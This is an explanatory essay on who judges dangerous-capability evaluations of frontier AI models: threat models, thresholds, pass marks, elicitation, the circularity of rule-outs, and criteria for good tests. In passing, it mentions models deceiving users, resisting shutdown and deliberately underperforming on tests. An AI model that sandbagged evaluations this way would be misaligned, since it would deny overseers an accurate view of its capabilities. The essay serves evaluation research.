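# Who decides whether a dangerous-capability evaluation is good enough, and what the public is told

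## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and where judgement enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations typically cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to carry out AI research or to keep itself running without human help. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests during training and before release, and use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early proposal for such tests, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had in mind harm as severe as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as orders of magnitude.

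Most tests of AI models do not evaluate dangerous capabilities. A general benchmark, for example, measures skill by scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. Skill is not dangerous by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment flawlessly and still barely help a novice, because he has no centrifuges. Developers do use benchmarks as evidence, including some with questions close to weapons knowledge. But a score becomes evidence of danger only once somebody has argued that the skill it measures would help a particular kind of person cause a particular harm.

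Researchers also test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users or resists shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues call these tests alignment evaluations and separate them from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A perfectly obedient model is still dangerous in the hands of a poisoner if it is capable enough. In a third kind of test, the tester attacks the developer's safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, to see whether they hold. Testers generally want these safeguards removed for a capability evaluation, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't. A developer's report that its model refused every dangerous request therefore gives some evidence about the safeguards but almost none about the model's capabilities.

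Several kinds of organisation are involved in dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers build the models and do most of the testing. Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test models or review a developer's tests, usually by arrangement with the developer. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, write methods and guidelines for others to adopt. Where a relevant law exists, regulators apply it.

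### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help a person with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The company, volunteers and numbers in this example are invented. The procedure is based mainly on *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It therefore reflects the industry's own description of the work. Real evaluations are messier, with steps that overlap or return to earlier ones.

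The developer starts with a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm with the model, and by what steps. It settles on a lone individual with a basic science degree, some money and a year to spare, who wants to produce a known virus. Choosing a trained virologist or a small state programme instead might have led to quite different results, because a novice may learn a great deal from a model that has nothing to teach an expert. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), each testing method rests on assumptions about the attacker that limit what its results can plausibly show. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes firms that also start this way in cybersecurity, mapping the routes to an attack and then designing tests based on them. Company staff usually draw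 up the threat model with outside specialists. Governments can contribute too, because detailed work on threat models often needs highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, as the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out.

Next the developer needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will say that the model requires stronger protections. For biology, the large companies use similar wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) summarises what they have in common as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they have. There is no agreed measure of "significantly", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their judgement. They also need a baseline for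 the comparison. If a developer compares its model with whatever else is available this year, every new model may look like a small step beyond the last, even as the total help available keeps growing. A baseline fixed at some past year avoids this problem, but over time it becomes less like the resources attackers actually have. The invented developer chooses its own baseline, ordinary web search without any AI assistant, and writes the threshold into its safety framework, the published policy that links capability thresholds to protections.

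The next judgement is which test to run. The cheapest option is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, using automated benchmarks. This takes days. A more informative option is to pick one obstacle that experts think stops novices, such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure, and test whether the model removes it. The most direct option, and by far the most expensive, is to have people work through a long stretch of the scenario with harmless materials, some with the model and some without. Experiments that compare people with and without the model are called uplift studies. CSIS reports two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did actual laboratory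 work, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the whole sequence. The two findings are compatible, but a developer who had run only the first study would have reported something very different from one who had run only the second.

The hypothetical developer pays for an uplift study, which recruits 60 volunteers, gives half of them the model, and asks everyone to complete a laboratory procedure on a harmless virus. The developer's evaluation team has to judge whether the procedure is a fair stand-in for the dangerous one. It also has to consider that the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find themselves. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about all such studies.

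Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. If the volunteers type vague questions into a model that refuses many requests, the developer will learn little about what it can do. So the team gives them a version with most refusals trained away, lets it search the literature, and teaches the volunteers to use it well. The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should aim at what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, so how much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model. Before its change of name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. A result that is sound on release day can also become outdated as elicitation methods improve. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, which had existed for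 many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance considerably. The evaluators usually decide when to stop, though outside evaluators are limited by the access the developer gives them.

Before running the test, the team should have fixed its pass mark, the result it will accept as showing that the model has reached the threshold. Say it required volunteers with the model to succeed at least twice as often as those without it. If 6 of the 30 without the model succeed and 12 of the 30 with it do, the model has reached the mark. If the team had instead required half of the assisted group to succeed, the same result would fall short, and the developer could report that the model stayed below the threshold. Biology doesn't determine which mark is right. The Frontier Model Forum counts choosing the mark among the hardest parts of testing whether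 a model removes an obstacle, and suggests expert performance as a natural reference point. If novices with the model still do much worse than experts, the obstacle probably remains. This comparison only works if the danger begins near expert level, which is also a judgement.

In most cases the developer's own staff set the pass mark, and not everyone sets it before testing. The AI Security Institute said it aimed to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers register their methods before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria once the results are in. It adds that this may sometimes be undesirable, because design flaws often appear only during testing. Both points are reasonable, but an outsider who sees that a pass mark has changed cannot easily tell whether it was changed to fix a flaw or to suit the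 developer.

The determination is the decision, based on all the evidence, about whether the model has reached the threshold. The study alone is not enough to settle it. With 30 people in each group, the difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +43, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a very large one. The developer will also look at other evidence, perhaps question sets on which the model beat professional virologists and the opinions of biologists who spent a week with it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rely on several kinds of evidence and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. A rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, is especially hard to support, because a small or poorly conducted study may miss a real capability. Someone senior must still decide. At OpenAI,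 an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework, and advises on safeguards and release, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A later OpenAI statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's determinations about whether a model's protections are sufficient.

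Last, the developer publishes a model report, often called a system card, and decides what to include. It might report the size of the groups, the pass mark, when it set that mark, and the interval. Or it might say only that an uplift study, together with other evidence, did not show the model to have reached the threshold. There can be good reasons for brevity, because Shevlane and colleagues warn that results, test questions and elicitation techniques may be useful to an attacker. But a reader of the short version could not tell that a different pass mark would have reversed the study's result.

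At nearly all of these steps, the person making the judgement works for the company whose model is being tested, which is why critics call such evaluations circular.

### Four things that go by the name of "standard"

When people ask whether an evaluation met the standard, they may have any of four things in mind.

| Term | What it settles | What it could look like in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
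| Quality standard | What an evaluation must be like to count as adequate | At least 200 volunteers, assigned at random, with a model that does not refuse |
| Capability threshold | The level of ability that calls for stronger protections | Significant help to a novice, compared with web search |
| Pass mark | The result on one test that shows whether the model has reached the threshold | Twice the success rate of the group without the model |
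| Reporting standard | What the developer must disclose about the evaluation | Group sizes, pass mark, uncertainty and elicitation methods |

The hypothetical developer set its own capability threshold and pass mark, and it worked under no quality or reporting standard. Such a developer can run a study too small to detect anything, truthfully announce that its model stayed below the threshold, and break no rule. Full disclosure would let readers see that the study was bad, but it wouldn't make the study good. Two companies that adopt the same threshold word for word can still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they use different pass marks.

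Official language doesn't always distinguish between these. The AI Security Institute wrote that a shared "standard for risk and capability thresholds" was needed, meaning agreement on the thresholds themselves and on the protections that go with them. Late in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed common safety standards that would set limits on capability and require companies to show adequate safeguards before exceeding them. A company could accept such standards and still have no agreed rule for how well it must test.

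### How the practice arose

OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes left the company in 2022 to found the group that became METR, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to a TIME profile of the group. Under its first name, ARC Evals, the group tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers use such tests in their decisions about training, release and security, and that independent auditors also test the models.

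Company policies followed quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety framework to September 2023; OpenAI published its own that December. The UK government began building its testing institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of them.

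Few of the people involved believed that the tests were good enough for how heavily governments and companies relied on them. "The evals are not ready," METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in early 2024. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify any system as safe. For a while this mattered less, because the models were far from having dangerous capabilities. METR's researchers gave them the best prompts they could find, useful tools and extra training, and the models still came nowhere near copying themselves across the internet. When models fell that far short, a badly chosen pass mark or a weak effort to draw out their abilities would rarely change the conclusion.

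At least in cybersecurity, the gap has now closed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. The judgements described above start to decide outcomes when a model is near a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a small gain on a benchmark can then correspond to a meaningful step towards danger, and that extrapolating from the score becomes less reliable. The thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that defines them.

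## The circularity problem

The charge that dangerous-capability evaluations are circular mixes together three problems. The first, which we can call the knowledge circle, is that evaluators end up judging the tests by the tests' own results. A test is adequate only if it would detect a dangerous capability in a model that had one, but evaluators find out which models have the capability mainly by running such tests. The second, the one-party problem, is that a single company writes the threshold, designs the test, sets the pass mark and gives the verdict. The third is a regress. An outsider who checks the company needs a standard, somebody must have set that standard, and one can ask how that person knew it was good enough.

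These problems need different remedies. Even with a perfect test, a company could set its threshold far too high or withhold the result. A company could also have no idea whether its test works, even if it had nothing to gain from the verdict.

### The knowledge circle, premise by premise

The argument is strongest against rule-outs, where it runs roughly as follows:

1. A negative result supports a rule-out only if the test would have detected the capability in a model that had it.
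2. To know that a test would detect the capability, evaluators need some other way of telling which models have it.
3. Evaluators have no other way of telling.
4. Therefore evaluators cannot know whether a negative result supports a rule-out.

The first premise is close to a definition, but it covers only negative results. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, evaluators have learned something even if they didn't know beforehand whether their test was sensitive. They may still misjudge the danger, because real networks may be harder to break into, but they don't have to worry that the test failed to reveal the ability. So the circularity mostly casts doubt on the finding that a model is not dangerous, which also lets a company release it with lighter protections.

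The second premise is too strong, because evaluators can recognise some bad tests from their design alone. The invented study in the previous section had 30 volunteers in each group. If the model really raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and the developer accepts only a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level, a study of that size would miss the effect about six times in ten. Anyone can calculate this without knowing anything about the model. But passing this check doesn't show that a test is good. A study with thousands of volunteers and flawless statistics may still measure the wrong skill, which a power calculation would not reveal.

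As for the third premise, tests are the main source of knowledge about what models can do, but not the only one. Users also discover abilities after release, as they did with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator can also create a known case by training a harmless skill into a model and teaching the model to hide it. She then asks a colleague who knows nothing about this to find out what the model can do. If the colleague's methods miss the planted skill, they would probably miss others.

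So the conclusion holds only in a weaker form. Evaluators can know that certain tests are bad and have varying confidence in the rest, but their confidence in ruling out a dangerous capability always depends partly on assumptions the test can't check. Physicists and sociologists have argued for decades about how much this should worry anyone.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. Joseph Weber, who pioneered the search for them, claimed that his detectors had picked them up. Six other experiments found nothing. Their results would refute Weber if their detectors worked. But a working detector registers gravitational waves when they arrive, and whether any had arrived was in dispute.

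The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing the scientists in 1972, named this problem the experimenter's regress. As Collins (2018) restates it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether an experiment was done properly is to look at the result. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, that check is useless, and they can argue indefinitely about whose experiment was competent. In this case the argument ended. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber, though Weber never changed his mind. In Collins's account, discrediting Weber took more than the negative results. Certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments counted as competent.

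The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks this understates the critics' evidence, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They reanalysed their own data with Weber's preferred procedure and still saw nothing. They also detected pulses of known energy that they fed into their detectors, which Weber could not do with his. He had admitted a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data that turned out to have been taken four hours apart. Franklin grants that no formal rule dictated the verdict, but he thinks the physicists reached a reasoned judgement.

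Collins answers the point about the pulses in *Paper 3*, a short commentary on his own 1985 book. He says that Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave closely enough for the check to mean anything. According to Nautilus, Weber did make a related suggestion, that his detector might be working in a more sensitive mode than the standard calculations assumed. Collins also denies ever having said that the critics behaved irrationally. The two men are therefore closer than their exchanges suggest, since neither thinks that a rule settled the matter or that the critics were being foolish.

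Franklin's list is the more useful side of the dispute for AI evaluators, because a critic can do everything on it without already knowing the answer. Evaluators can swap tests, rerun one another's analyses and check whether a method finds a skill that somebody planted in a model. But Collins's objection applies to the planted skill, because a skill that an evaluator recently trained into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged by itself over months of training.

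The teams running the large detectors that succeeded Weber's later had fake signals secretly inserted into their data, to practise for a real one. Collins watched two of these exercises and concluded that the data still could not settle the question alone, because the analysis relied on procedures whose validity nobody could prove. The accepted detection came on 14 September 2015. Collins notes that scientists have since been able to judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, because everybody agrees what a competent one should find.

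Dangerous-capability testing would reach the same stage once everybody agreed that a particular model had the capability, because any test that model failed would then be suspect. Cybersecurity may be getting there. OpenAI has placed its model Astra at its "Critical" level, so a cyber test on which Astra does badly now looks doubtful, although OpenAI made that determination itself. There is no such agreed case for biological weapons, and it would be better not to wait for one.

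### Thermometers without a true thermometer

Collins describes a dispute that ended. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells a more encouraging story in *Inventing Temperature*, about people who built good instruments without having a good one to start from.

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of that name, describes a circularity in early attempts to measure temperature. Temperature (X) can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from something that can, the height of a liquid in a tube (Y). This requires knowing the law that connects them, X = f(Y), but finding f by experiment requires already having values of X. The choice of liquid mattered, because thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water gave different readings in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26.

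In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. At the calculated midpoint, 40 on his 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. However, his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

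Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, not that they be shown to give the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Near 350 degrees, two made with different glass gave readings 6.5 degrees apart. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault still used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of some thin tubes inside his air thermometer. This was legitimate because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the final reading.

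Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of an inquiry to correct that position. People began with bodily sensations of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with those sensations, and then trusted the instruments over sensation where the two conflicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats this process as circular but not viciously so, because each round makes the instruments and the theory fit together better.

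Regnault's demand also applies to AI, and checking it takes few resources. Two teams run the same kind of test on the same model, each with its own questions and prompts, and see whether they get the same result. If they don't, the test isn't yet measuring anything stable. Gradually correcting a starting point works for AI too. Evaluators can start with biologists' rough opinions about which models help novices, build tests that mostly agree with those opinions, and later use the tests to find out where the biologists were wrong.

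Other parts of the history of thermometry apply poorly to AI evaluation. Regnault assumed that an object has one temperature at a time, but a model may not have one level of a capability, since what it can do varies with who uses it, with which tools and after how much effort. Two tests that disagree may both be right about different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses concepts, such as poverty, that several philosophers think lose part of their meaning on any single scale. "Significant help to a novice" looks like another such concept. A model might also underperform on a test deliberately, which a thermometer can't do. Finally, the way water boils did not change in the 75 years between De Luc's mixtures and Regnault's results, whereas AI evaluators get a new model every few months.

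Even in physics, agreement between methods has limits as evidence. Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, but his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's summary of Chang's account, each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

### Two honest laboratories

Two hypothetical laboratories, North and South, test the same AI model. Both are charities with no ties to the developer, and both publish everything. They want to know whether the model can take over a small company's computer network with almost no human help. They accept the same threshold, and before testing they set the same pass mark of success on at least half of 40 practice networks. The model succeeds on 4 networks in North's test and 26 in South's, so North announces that it is below the threshold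 and South announces that it is not.

South says that North gave the model poor tools and stopped too early. North says that South's networks had no defenders, so a success on them proves little. A third laboratory could test the model too, but whichever side its result favoured would call it competent, and the other side would find fault with its networks. This is Collins's regress, and it arises here even though nobody has a financial interest or has been dishonest.

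The laboratories can still make progress by doing what Weber's critics did and exchanging their methods. Say each runs its own tools on the other's networks, with these results:

| | North's networks | South's networks |
|---|---|---|
| North's tools | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| South's tools | 9 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

South's tools are only slightly better, and the verdict depends on the networks, whichever tools the model has. So the laboratories can drop most of their argument about elicitation and ask whose networks look more like those of actual small companies. They can answer that by surveying small companies, without testing any AI model, so a large part of their dispute is no longer circular.

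Some of the circularity remains. A third set of tools that neither laboratory has thought of might get the model through 30 of North's networks, and no survey will establish whether such tools exist. The survey may also find that half of all small companies resemble North's networks and half resemble South's, which would show that the laboratories' shared threshold was vague.

If the developer had run North's test itself, readers would have a further reason for doubt, because the developer might have chosen hard networks to get a reassuring answer. Giving the test to an independent laboratory removes that doubt, as would letting one body set the pass mark and another give the verdict. Both are good remedies for the one-party problem, provided the evaluators have no conflicts of interest of their own. But they don't resolve the disagreement between North and South, two honest laboratories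 that reached opposite verdicts.

### How far the proposed remedies go

One obvious way out is to compare evaluations with what happens outside the test. If evaluators said that a model couldn't help with an attack and it then does, they were visibly wrong. Uplift studies partly provide this outside check, because they measure what people accomplish and not just how well the model answers. But when attacks are rare, a year without one is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous capability, and that a model with the capability would have a 5% chance of leading to a visible attack in any given year. After a year without an attack, she should lower her estimate that the model has the capability from 50% to just under 49%. Relying on attacks to reveal mistakes also defeats the purpose of testing, which is to find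 dangerous capabilities before they cause harm.

Evaluators can also check whether different methods give the same result. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same dots in cells through microscopes that work on quite different physical principles, and that it would be a preposterous coincidence if all of them produced the same illusion. Similarly, if an exam, a laboratory exercise and a week of probing by experts all suggest that a model can't help a novice, the conclusion is more credible than if it rested on only one of them. How much more credible depends on whether the methods could share a mistake, and three tests with a common weakness may be worth little more than one. For example, all three would underestimate the model if they used the same version and it still refused many requests, or if it underperformed on purpose.

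Evaluators can protect themselves from their own expectations by fixing predictions in advance. When Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, they looked for errors in their experiment only until they got the value 1, which agreed with their theory. Physicists settled on a different value after others repeated the experiment. An evaluator who expects a model to fail, and stops improving her prompts as soon as it does, makes the same mistake. She can guard against it by deciding beforehand how much effort to spend.

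Rules set in advance can change for good reasons. Particle physicists used to accept a new particle if its signal stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance 0.27% of the time. They raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which happens by chance 0.0064% of the time, after somebody noticed that physicists plotted so many graphs every year that some would pass by luck. An outsider could check that reason, and it didn't favour any particular discovery.

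Evaluators could also check an exam by using it to predict results outside the exam. They might predict in advance that any model scoring below 30% will fail a certain laboratory task, and then run the task. Enough correct predictions would be evidence for the exam that doesn't depend on its own results. But they would show only that the exam predicts performance on the task, and nobody is going to test directly whether the task predicts a real attack.

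### Declaring the assumptions

All of these remedies still rely on some assumptions. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, accept this in *Declare and Justify* (2024) and propose that developers write the assumptions down. They list three behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities. They think all three might be defensible when the worry is misuse by people, but much harder to defend when the worry is that the model will cause harm on its own.

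| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by the model acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly defensible, though difficult for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the stand-in task cannot do the dangerous one | Possibly defensible, if evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as attackers do | Unclear how to defend, because the model may succeed in ways no human would |
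| Evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately | Possibly defensible, if evaluators get more access than attackers will, such as a version without safety training | Unclear how to defend, because better methods may exist or the model may underperform on purpose |

In the second row, failure on the stand-in task rules out success on the dangerous task only if the model must be able to do the first to do the second. A developer might test whether a model can design a virus from scratch, see it fail, and overlook the fact that an attacker could use the model to find a supplier who doesn't check customers. Even if the test measures design ability well, it doesn't rule out this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to design the virus.

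Companies also use evaluations to decide whether the next model will be safe to train. They look for precursors, the milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind this use. Three are the earlier assumptions applied to future routes to harm and to precursors. The other four are new: that precursors must come first, that the gap in computing power between a precursor and the dangerous ability is large enough for a test to catch the precursor in time, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Of these four, they think only the tracking may be feasible, especially if developers are required to report honestly. Nobody can yet predict the size of the gap or show that it exists. Forecasters could earn trust with a good record, but none had one when the paper appeared,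 and there may be too few generations of models left before the dangerous ones to build it.

They want regulation to require developers to defend their assumptions before outside experts and to publish them unless publication would help attackers. If the defence fails, the developer may report what the model did on the specific tests but may not infer that the model is safe. For high-risk systems, they say development should stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability.

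Publishing the list of assumptions would give critics something definite to attack. If North had declared that its practice networks resembled those of real small companies, South could have checked that claim against the survey. Publication would not break the knowledge circle, though, because an assumption such as "We drew out the model's abilities adequately" only restates the original problem. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would also count it against a developer if it can't tell whether its test works. At present, the developer may still treat a negative result from such a test as reassuring.

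The obvious objection is that the rule is too strict. According to the two researchers, nobody in 2024 knew how to justify the assumptions about models acting on their own, so applying the rule strictly would have stopped work on every system judged high-risk in that respect. The researchers would probably accept this. A developer would reply that no industry justifies its safety assumptions to that standard before building anything. Developers could instead be required to declare their assumptions but not to halt. The declarations would still be useful, though a developer could then admit that it had no justification and carry on.

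The proposal also runs into the regress. The outside experts must decide whether a justification is adequate, but Barnett and Thiergart give no standard for this beyond requiring a high probability. Anyone who writes a standard will then have to decide whether it is adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the history of measurement looks unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point free of presuppositions. Physicists settled the dispute over Weber's results without such a starting point, which gives some hope here too.

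When Collins started his research, however, a state-of-the-art gravitational-wave detector fitted into one laboratory room and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, so a physicist who trusted neither Weber nor his critics could build one. An outsider who distrusts an AI developer's evaluation has to ask the developer for access to the model, because they can't build a copy themselves.

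## What makes an evaluation good

North and South, the two honest laboratories, could make progress because each had a specific complaint about the other's test. South objected to the weak tools in North's test, and North objected to the undefended networks in South's. Complaints about dangerous-capability evaluations mostly concern one of seven things: the link to the threat model, construct validity, elicitation, the human baseline, the scoring rule, the stated uncertainty and reproducibility. An evaluation that fails on one of these cannot make up for it by doing well on another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flawless experiment with a badly chosen measure of success gives a credible answer to the wrong question.

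### Seven criteria and tests that fail them

An evaluation is linked to its threat model if success on the test would bring the attacker in that model closer to the harm. The virus-design test in the previous section fails this criterion because an attacker who can buy the virus doesn't need to design it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that invited proposals for better evaluations in 2025, preferred to fund tests of specific dangerous abilities over tests of general skill. For example, it favored a test of cyberattack over a test of programming, and favored a cyberattack test even more if it focused on the steps where attackers get stuck.

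A test can address the right threat and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Open Philanthropy takes this to mean that high scorers would do well at the real task and low scorers would do badly. High scorers on a multiple-choice exam about laboratory technique may not do well at the real task, since a model can pick the right answer out of five and still be unable to tell a beginner why his cells are dying. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026. It gives a related reason to doubt earlier benchmarks, which is that they use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary work.

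Automatic scoring creates a similar problem. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and that the results overstate what models achieve in messy real work. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR has been adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Naam's objection probably applies less to cyberattacks, because an attacker usually knows whether he has got in.

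Elicitation is sufficient if the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. A developer fails this criterion if it gives its model one attempt and no tools on a hacking task that a professional would spend a week on, using many software tools.

A score of 40% means little to a reader who doesn't know how people do on the same test. A human baseline provides that comparison. Which people to test depends on the threat model, and Open Philanthropy often wants both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives. A baseline from unmotivated volunteers who had ten minutes each isn't useful, even if it lets a developer announce that its model has beaten humans.

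The scoring rule determines what counts as success and who decides. If evaluators grade a laboratory protocol by the share of its steps that are correct, a protocol with one fatal mistake in ten steps gets 90%, although nobody could use it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the quality evaluators care about with the number they use to represent it. They also advise against letting a model grade answers from its own model family, because models tend to give their own output higher scores.

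Any result from a limited number of trials needs a statement of its uncertainty. If a developer reports a 30% success rate without saying that this was three tasks out of ten, readers cannot know that the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

Finally, an evaluation is reproducible if another team with the same access could repeat it and get much the same result. To repeat it, the team would need more than the score. It would need the exact version of the model and what Carro and colleagues call the operational context, which includes settings, tools and the limit on how much text the model may produce. Even then, the two teams may reach the same conclusion but get different numbers. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large social science project in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original qualitative conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. Agreement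 on the conclusion is enough for a model far below a threshold, but near a threshold a modest change in the number can change the verdict.

### The statistics of a rule-out

A model's success on a realistic practice network is informative even if the elicitation was poor. Ruling out a capability requires more, because the claim covers every way an attacker might use the model, and evaluators have tried only some of them.

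A model that fails a simple exercise probably can't carry out a real attack, but passing the exercise doesn't show that it can. Easy tests were therefore useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities as long as models failed them, but they become uninformative once models pass. For this reason, Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests on which a high score would itself be compelling evidence of danger.

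Suppose a model fails every run of a hard test. If its true chance of success on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, at that rate |
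|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

A developer whose model failed in all ten runs can truthfully say that it never succeeded, although the data are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. Even 59 failures in 59 runs may not be reassuring, because they are compatible with a 5% success rate. A model with that rate would more likely than not succeed at least once in 20 attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can retry without penalty and recognise a success.

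The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and evaluators can easily violate that assumption. If a faulty tool caused all 59 failures, they amount to a single observation. If all the runs were attempts at one task, the bound applies only to that task.

A low upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to the prompts, tools and limits used in the test, so better elicitation can still produce a much higher rate. Imagine that a team runs a model 59 times on a practice network and it never succeeds. A second team lets the model keep notes and gives it ten times as long, and it succeeds in 12 of 20 runs. The first team made no statistical mistake, but it tested a badly equipped model, and attackers will equip theirs as well as they can. Ten thousand failures with the same setup would have lowered the bound to 0.03% and made it seem more certain, wrongly, that the model can't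 do the task.

Evaluators can reduce this doubt by recording how the score changes as they put in more effort. If the score barely changes after they double the effort several times, the model may be near its limit, but a new technique could still raise the score. Open Philanthropy listed how scores change with effort among the research questions it would fund.

### One model, three scores

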